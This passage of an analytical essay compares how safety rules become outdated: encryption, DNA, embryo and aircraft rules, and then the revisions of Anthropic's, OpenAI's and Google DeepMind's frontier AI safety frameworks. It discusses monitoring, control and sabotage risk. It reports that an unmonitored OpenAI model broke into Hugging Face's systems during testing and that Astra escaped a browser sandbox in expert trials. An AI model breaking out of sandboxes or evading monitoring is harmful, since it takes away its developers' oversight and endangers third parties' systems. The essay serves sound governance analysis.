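In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Biologists themselves had asked for caution because they feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a dangerous gene, escape and spread. NIH set four levels of physical containment, the highest of which resembled a germ-warfare laboratory, and required weakened bacteria for many experiments. For some of these experiments, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was allowed to survive outside the laboratory.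 NIH banned a few kinds of experiment altogether.

The rules were based on the assumption that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, might become a dangerous germ. Some evidence against this already existed in 1975, when British researchers fed K-12 to volunteers and found that it survived poorly in the gut. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. Roy Curtiss, who had bred a weakened strain for the new rules and had been among the more cautious scientists, had come to a similar view that spring.

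NIH's relaxed rules, published in December 1978, took effect on 2 January 1979, eighteen months after Falmouth. They exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment levels for many others. By 1982, further revisions had exempted most work with K-12 and replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review.

This is the quickest change of the five because the scientists who bore the delays and expense of the strict rules could also test whether the rules were necessary, and NIH had a standing committee to hear them. But the same arrangement gives grounds for suspicion. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that scientists had answered a narrow question about epidemics and treated the answer as if it covered the hazards in general, at a time when researchers and industry both wanted fewer restrictions. Nearly fifty years without a known epidemic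 from such work supports the decision on K-12. It is weaker evidence that the process was sound, because carelessly relaxing an unnecessary rule would have had the same result.

### Fourteen days

In 1979 an American ethics board suggested that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the beginning of an individual. Warnock's committee also wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and other countries adopted it.

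For decades the limit barely restricted researchers, because they could rarely keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In May 2016 teams at Rockefeller University and the University of Cambridge reported that they had kept embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. They ended the experiments to stay within the limit. In *Nature* that month, three scholars called for a review of the rule.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, kept the ban in its 2016 edition. In May 2021 it removed longer culture from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion before any country allowed it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. But a professional society can only advise, and in countries with a statutory limit, the legislature decides.

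It is not clear that any validity condition for the 14-day rule failed. The committee's moral argument depends on what happens in the embryo at 14 days, and better culture methods do not affect that. But with those methods, the rule now prevents research that was not possible before. Supporters of a longer limit say this research is important because many birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, and scientists have few other ways to study them. Opponents reply that a limit does little good if people reopen it as soon as it stops someone from doing something. Both sides have a point, and the same argument will arise over any promise about AI models that a developer made before it could build them.

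### New versions of an old aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an aircraft as a change to an existing design. Changed parts must normally meet current requirements, though the FAA can make exceptions where an update would be impractical or add little safety. Unchanged parts can often stay under older requirements. The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in December 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the same certificate in March 2017.

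The idea behind this is sensible, because decades of safe flights are strong evidence about a part, often better than a calculation showing that a new part meets a new rule. But the method also assumes that engineers can judge each change more or less separately, and that assumption weakens as changes accumulate.

Since January 2011 the FAA had required new designs to have a warning system that ranks alerts by urgency. Boeing obtained an exception for parts of that rule on the MAX after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, the *Seattle Times* reported in 2019. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, according to a House of Representatives committee's 2020 report, which gave it another reason to leave the cockpit alone. Contracts and training, as well as the certificate,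 thus depended on the old design.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault, but had not tested their responses with all the alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. An international panel of regulators recommended that the FAA assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

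Old requirements explain only part of this. MCAS was new, and making it rely on one sensor was a poor decision under any version of the rules. Nobody has shown that the modern alerting system would have prevented either crash.

Congress changed the law in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. It ordered the FAA to revise its process for certifying changed designs, and barred it from certifying new airliners without modern crew alerting after the end of 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two other versions of the MAX by then. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

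### The lags compared

| Rule | Evidence against it | Change | Lag | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bit DES key | August 1993 | March 2000 (existing systems only); May 2005 (withdrawn) | 6½ years; nearly 12 years | Public break, July 1998 |
| Password composition and expiry | October 2010 | June 2017 | 6 years 8 months | Research on real passwords |
| Recombinant DNA containment | June 1977 | January 1979 | 18 months | Expert reviews |
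| 14-day embryo limit | May 2016, when it began to restrict research | May 2021 (professional guidelines) | 5 years | Advance in the laboratory |
| Older requirements for changed aircraft | October 2018 | December 2020 (statute) | 26 months | Two crashes |

The aviation figure makes the lag look shorter because it counts from a crash. The FAA already had a newer alerting rule in 2011, and counting from then would make the lag almost ten years.

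Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. Officials reaffirmed DES three times, and NIST revised its password guideline twice before removing the estimates. The reviewers had no agreed figure, such as the price of a key-search machine, at which they would have to change the rule. Still, the 1993 review of DES did some good. NIST said then that it would look at alternatives by 1998, and it began the search for the Advanced Encryption Standard in January 1997, eighteen months before EFF finished its machine.

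That machine affected the old standard much faster, since NIST proposed restricting single DES within six months. EFF could stage the demonstration because it was cheap and because decrypting a message written for a contest harmed no one. Many dangers can't be demonstrated this way. An AI developer can safely show that its model passes an old biology test, but it can't let someone try to make a weapon to show that the model would help them.

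Accidents also prompt quick changes, but only after people have died, and the changes tend to address the last accident. Congress concentrated on crew alerts and changes to existing designs because the 737 MAX crashes had raised those issues, and it made an exception when the new rule threatened two more versions of the MAX.

The password rules were a burden, like the DNA rules, yet they lasted more than four times as long after the evidence appeared. This counts against concluding from the DNA rules that regulators loosen rules faster than they tighten them. The DNA rules may have changed sooner because a few hundred laboratories bore the full burden of containment and could argue their case to NIH, while millions of office workers each lost a few minutes to the password rules and had no reason to write to NIST.

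Even eighteen months would be slow for AI. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model's time horizon grows 32-fold in that period.

All five rules are also well known because something went wrong with them or people fought over them, so most outdated standards probably don't last as long. In May 1993, for example, NIST published a less famous standard for computing a short digital fingerprint of a file. The NSA soon found a flaw, and NIST issued a corrected version in April 1995, three years before outside researchers published an attack on the original. Few products had used the flawed version by then, so it was easy to replace and drew little attention from historians.

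## Which of Anthropic's 2023 rules survived, and why were the others changed?

None of the four numbers that governed testing in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, is still in force. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times in less than three years, whereas NIST took nearly twelve years to withdraw DES after Wiener showed how cheaply someone could break it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, ends with a changelog that gives reasons for most of the changes. It still appeared to be current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing newer on the policy page than a risk report from August. Anthropic has told investors that it may rewrite the policy again, according to a news briefing, Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026).

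A rule that a company keeps changing is not entrenched, but a company can also call a rule outdated when it is only inconvenient. Checking whether the rule's validity condition had failed, and whether the replacement still guards against the same danger, helps distinguish an outdated rule from an inconvenient one. A change made just before the rule would have become a burden also deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead.

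### A buffer larger than the interval

The 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a class of models with a set of protections. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. These models required better security and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without the protections for its level.

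To keep that promise, the company had to notice a dangerous model early. It committed to testing for ASL-3 abilities each time a model's effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run. Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation and build in a sixfold safety buffer, so that each test would raise an alarm while the model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

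The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that a test would raise the alarm before a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm goes off at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its next test comes at 396. That test raises the alarm, and the model can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600, so training can continue while the testers finish their work. With a threefold buffer, the alarm would go off at 200, so a model could pass at 199 units and become dangerous at 600, before its next test at 796.

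How long the 1.5-fold margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. In an example from Version 3.4, compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, the margin lasts about 2.2 months and a test is due every 7.6 months. At twice the pace, or 81-fold growth in a year, the margin lasts 1.1 months and a test is due every 3.8 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a target of about a month for testing and the decision that followed, which would have used up nearly all of the margin at the faster pace. One advantage of the fourfold rule over a fixed schedule was that it required more frequent tests when models improved faster.

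### The 2024 compliance review

The buffer could work only if testers could predict how much better a model would do with six times the effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic published the second version of the policy and acknowledged that testers couldn't do this. In an accompanying review of how well it had followed the first version, Anthropic reported four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

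The latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy listed for testing autonomy. They thought the new tasks better measured the same level of ability, which was doing work that takes an expert two to eight hours. But on one reading of the policy, they should have amended it before switching tasks.

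So the staff arguably violated the wording of a rule to serve its purpose. If they had followed it strictly, they would have kept using a worse test until someone changed the document. Practice had moved away from the written standard, as it had at NASA before the *Challenger* accident, but Anthropic publicly reported the departure and rewrote the standard.

Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the interval, to the replaced tasks by no longer fixing tests in the policy, and to the missing buffer by dropping the requirement. For the weak elicitation, it kept the existing standard and set out to do better by tracking the gaps. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what staff had done. That could easily happen when people first try to apply an untested policy. It could also happen when a company assesses its own compliance, and readers have only Anthropic's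 word that the risk was minimal.

| Earlier rule | What Anthropic did | Reason in the changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute | Kept it until February 2026, then left it out of version 3.0 | None specific to this rule |
| Test every three months | Lengthened the interval to six months, October 2024 | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| Sixfold safety buffer | Dropped it, October 2024 | The science of testing could not support a precise figure |
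| 1% of compute for elicitation | Told testers to match a likely attacker's effort, October 2024 | Fixed methods go out of date |
| Autonomous replication brings ASL-3 | Made it a checkpoint for further testing, October 2024 | That level of ability did not call for ASL-3 |
| Tests specified in advance | Required an argued case for each model, October 2024 | Fixed tests can miss dangers or be too strict |
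| Define the next level's tests before reaching it | Dropped the promise, March 2025 | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| ASL-3 security covers most insiders | Excluded insiders with access to model weights, May 2025 | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks |

Most of these rules were changed because staff had tried to apply them and found that they were impractical or measured the wrong thing, not because models had outgrown them. The rules were also easy to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. No customer or regulator has to agree. If path dependence preserves only the rules that much of an organisation's other work depends on, a number in a voluntary policy should be among the first things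 to change.

The ASL-3 protections, the part of the rules with the most engineering behind it, survived. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and security for the model's weights. The main threshold behind them, significant help to people with basic technical training, has barely changed since 2025, though it now covers only chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones. This continuity is not entrenchment, because the danger that the protections address has grown.

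A surviving rule can still fail in practice. Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but it ran 133 million contractor chats without them before closing the gap in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Corrections

The change that is easiest to defend as a correction is the move away from tests specified in advance. Anthropic's board originally had to approve particular tests, but the company's most accurate tests changed often. From October 2024, the company instead had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Version 2.2 explicitly allows for a long period in which the company can neither show that a model is close to a threshold nor rule out the danger.

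This happened in May 2025, when the company's biology tests had become ambiguous and it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Under a fixed test, it would have had to accept a pass or fail result that it had good reason to distrust. The drawback of the new approach is that it depends on judgement. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that two developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

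The change to the autonomous replication threshold also looks like a correction. Autonomous replication meant a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic said it had chosen this threshold in 2023 mainly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. By late 2024 it thought the ability levels it had first considered did not justify ASL-3. Under the replacement, Anthropic would test a model more fully once it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and would aim to be close to meeting the ASL-3 security standard by then.

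METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a little over five hours, falls in the middle of that range. Anthropic had put ASL-3 security in place about six months before releasing the model, so replacing the original trigger probably reduced protection only slightly, whether or not that trigger was too strict.

The change to elicitation is harder to grade. Version 2.2 requires testers to assume that an attacker might steal the model or get past its safeguards. They must test versions without safety training and allow for the fine-tuning, software and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. This is a better standard than a percentage of compute, since 1% spent badly reveals little. But it is harder to audit, because an auditor who could once check the percentage from the accounts must now decide who a realistic attacker is.

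### Loosenings

Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval because frequent testing had taken time that teams could have spent improving their methods. The missing elicitation techniques support this, and fewer, more careful tests may well reveal more. But the longer interval also depended on models not changing too much between tests, and that has become less true. The time horizon of frontier models now grows 3.2-fold in six months, up from 1.8-fold at the pace METR reported in March 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) partly reversed the change by requiring a risk report every three to six months, and the company must publish a separate analysis if it deploys a much more capable model in between.

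Dropping the sixfold buffer was partly a correction and partly a loosening. The condition for it had never held, so keeping the number would have implied a precision that nobody had. But the buffer addressed a real danger, because a model just below a threshold can cross it before the next test. Version 2.2 replaces the buffer with informal forecasts, and a footnote allows but doesn't require the Responsible Scaling Officer to restrict further training when a model is only just below the threshold. Anthropic could have kept a cruder safeguard that needed no prediction, such as a requirement to test twice as often once a model came close.

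In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities develop at different rates, so a model might be far along in biology and well behind in automating research. This is a fair criticism of the levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections, and it added another weapons threshold in the same revision.

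The original promise was also meant to make the company write its next set of rules before it needed them. Seven weeks after dropping it, Anthropic activated ASL-3. In the policy then in force, Anthropic expected the next weapons threshold to require ASL-4 protections but left the details to "a future update". In the next version, in February 2026, it stopped listing controls for future levels because it considered such lists too rigid. Version 3.4 keeps the ASL labels only for protections that already exist.

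Of the changes, the exclusion of insiders was made closest to when the rule would take effect. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The revision excluded anyone who had access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, so it covered only the insiders least able to steal a model.

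Anthropic called the change minor for two reasons. The weapons threshold concerned many people using an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a general method of getting past the filters than through theft, and only a few employees could steal the weights. The research threshold concerned AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker, because one employee who published the weights could give a model without safeguards to anyone with the hardware to run it. Anthropic's stated reasons also include no new evidence about models or insiders. The company may still have been right that defending against its own most trusted engineers would have cost a lot and achieved little. The timing suggests that the approaching deadline prompted the change, which let the company meet its standard with less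 protection.

One later revision lowered the level of damage required to meet the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but raised the level of help the AI system must be able to provide. In version 3.0, the threshold covered systems that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has covered damage comparable to COVID-19, but the system must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a project would otherwise need. Without knowing how current models measure up to each version, an outsider can't tell whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach overall.

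### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, because models that speed up AI development could improve faster than people could assess the risks. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

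In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level researcher as a standard. The standard's nearest replacement applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, regardless of how skilled the systems are at research.

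Anthropic escaped little by removing the line, though it could look as if the company did so just as a model reached it. Crossing the line would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It already had the security and had just published much of the written case. A bigger problem was the evidence behind the company's first Risk Report, published that same month, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. The autonomy tests had saturated by then, and the argument relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

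The upper threshold stayed, but its definition kept changing.

| Version | What counts as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI capabilities, rather than researchers' output, improve at twice the rate |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must be twice the fastest sustained before AI contributed much, automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely |

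Version 3.4 also counts the threshold as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification, but the two readings of the February text differ widely. Suppose that computing power and better algorithms contribute equally to progress, as in version 3.4's example, and that the pace of algorithmic discovery rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Doubling their productivity would then make algorithmic discovery about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. To double overall progress through algorithms alone, discovery would have to run three times as fast, which takes nine times the productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning but puts the figure at around tenfold, because new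 ideas also get harder to find. Anyone who had read the February text as being about productivity would therefore have expected the threshold to be reached far earlier.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed from ninefold growth a year to threefold without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold, AI would be doubling the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but the actual pace would not have changed. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and it admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". The choice is reasonable for this purpose but less useful for detecting how much the company depends on AI to do its research, which could rise a long way before the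 overall pace changed.

Anthropic's new definition of the threshold took effect a week before 15 July, the date covered by the company's next assessment against it. The available evidence doesn't show whether the result would have been different under the old wording.

### Met on expectation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The company gave METR a private version of the report and a good deal of internal data for an outside assessment that ran from mid-August to late October. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

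METR reviewed that part of the report and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

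The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. In version 3.4's example, it is the difference between 76-fold and 81-fold growth in a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a second METR study, of progress up to October, also found roughly double the earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes values well below the threshold and well above it. Cotra judged from the published part of the study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

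Anthropic's position changed within weeks, and the changes appeared in the documents for its planned share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though the company called this finding uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not by what it had seen current models do.

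The policy allows such a determination because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to apply. This is better than requiring proof, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waited for them would act late. But Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check them. The filing doesn't identify the models or give the size or date of the acceleration that the company expects.

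The consequences of crossing the AI R&D-5 threshold have changed more than its definition. Version 2.2 required any model that reached it to have at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model's weights. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that level of protection for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better than the outsiders it pays at finding holes in its filters.

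Anthropic attributes this to competition, since a developer that stopped to meet the higher standard might leave the lead to less careful ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on, though he credits it with saying so in advance. The texts support calling the change to the security requirement a loosening. Nothing in them suggests that a model able to speed up AI research had become less worth stealing, and Anthropic still recommends the stronger protection to everyone.

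Anthropic still has some firm obligations once it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which makes the model "highly capable" under the policy. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must have an outside expert review it. Anthropic must also delay development and deployment as needed in two cases. The first is if it is clearly in the lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. The November determination is based on models that do not exist yet, and it leaves open whether any current model meets the definition. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

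## What made OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrite their frameworks?

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework in the time Anthropic took to publish nine. OpenAI released the first, a beta, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the framework again, partly because a model it was building might have reached the highest danger level. Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework in smaller steps, publishing four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

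### Four levels become two

OpenAI's beta framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated the risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Staff were to test a model without safeguards, add the safeguards and run the same tests again. OpenAI could release the model only if its second score was Medium or lower in every category, and could keep developing it only if that score was High or lower. The company called these levels "speculative" because the study of catastrophic AI risk was so new.

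Running the same tests before and after adding safeguards had a weakness. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test, but its score doesn't show whether the refusals would hold up against a determined attacker. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the method flawed and replaced the second score with a written Safeguards Report. Staff now list the ways a model could cause severe harm and test the protection against each one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

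Without a second score, the Medium ceiling had no purpose. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. This was a reasonable simplification, but the Medium level had served as an early warning. In cybersecurity, for example, it covered models that made skilled attackers about twice as fast at key tasks. The lowest level is now High, at which a model needs safeguards before release. Under Version 2, staff are meant to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so the early warning now depends on their forecasts.

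The twelve entries in OpenAI's version 2 change log leave out some changes. The beta required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, which would happen about every 3.8 months if compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example. Version 2 drops this rule and ties testing mainly to releases and major internal uses, with tests during development if forecasts justify them. OpenAI had a good reason to stop relying on compute, because new reasoning methods were improving models without as much extra training. But the change can leave longer gaps between tests during development.

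OpenAI also narrowed its elicitation in version 2, although the change log lists only added detail. Under the beta, staff were to test models that they had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Under version 2, they are to test a model that rarely refuses, with the best available software around it, and fine-tuning appears only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. This approach is sensible for customers who can't change the model, but it poorly represents a thief, who could fine-tune stolen weights.

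### Persuasion leaves and partly returns

Version 2 also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI limited the framework to severe harm, which it defined as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said persuasion did not fit these criteria and needed society-wide responses, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. OpenAI said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate misuse.

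This argument works for the lower levels of the old category. The beta's Medium level covered models about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and such models are unlikely to cause thousands of deaths. Its Critical level covered models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI gave no evidence that such a model was impossible or that its effects would stay below the new limit. The company could have kept the Critical level and dropped the others.

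Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI took up the subject again in May 2026, but in a separate document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its section on manipulation doesn't set capability levels, and OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

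In the other three risk areas, the new document has three tiers. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two closely follow the Critical and High thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, and the lowest covers weaker models. Legal requirements therefore brought back a discarded category and something like the discarded levels, but not the old rule against releasing models rated above Medium.

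### If a competitor releases a dangerous model

A new clause in version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

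The argument for this is reasonable. If anyone can download a model that helps with a cyberattack, strict filters on a similar model prevent fewer attacks than before, while still getting in the way of legitimate users. But the final condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. If several developers had the same clause, one reckless release could let all of them lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. Each adjustment might add little risk on its own, even if all of them together added a lot.

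OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026. Competitors can also affect a decision without the clause, because under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is instructed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave that risk.

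Google DeepMind's version 2.0, published two months before OpenAI's, was looser. It said the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI was treating its newest models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

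OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules but kept testing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On another hardened system, it gave an ordinary account full control.

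On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all outside use in which Astra can operate tools.

The second part of the threshold that Astra met had been in the framework, word for word, since 2023. OpenAI made the first part easier to meet in 2025 by replacing "across all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's test results clearly fit the new wording, but would not have shown that it could break into all software. The revision therefore made the framework stricter, and the threshold applied to Astra sixteen months later.

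The rules for what to do next were much less complete. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level, but it did not contain those standards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule is debatable. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that other training continued under the stricter security rules. If those rules count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI had a case for continuing. But it was writing the standard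 while deciding whether its own model met it, and less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

### What had gone out of date

In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for new safeguards: Astra, and another unreleased model that, during testing, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework "dates back to 2023". That fairly describes the Critical thresholds, but much of the procedure around them, including the Safeguards Reports and the clause about competitors, was new in 2025.

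Both versions treated release as the main point of danger for any model below Critical, an older assumption that mattered more than any threshold. Under the beta, OpenAI could continue developing a High model as long as its security would prevent theft of the model. Version 2 added protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, but required it only for models rated High in cybersecurity and only before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique from April 2025, welcomed this attention to internal use but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. A model could do harm during testing, before large-scale internal use or release.

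Version 2 of OpenAI's framework warned that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could weaken the company's control over every other risk. Yet OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company having underestimated the model.

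That explanation points to a forecasting error more than to entrenchment. The demand for computing power may have contributed to the gap, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. But OpenAI has not said that this was the reason, and it accepted the extra computing within weeks of the breach.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new versions must go through alignment tests and a period of restricted use before employees can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI changed these practices without first changing the framework.

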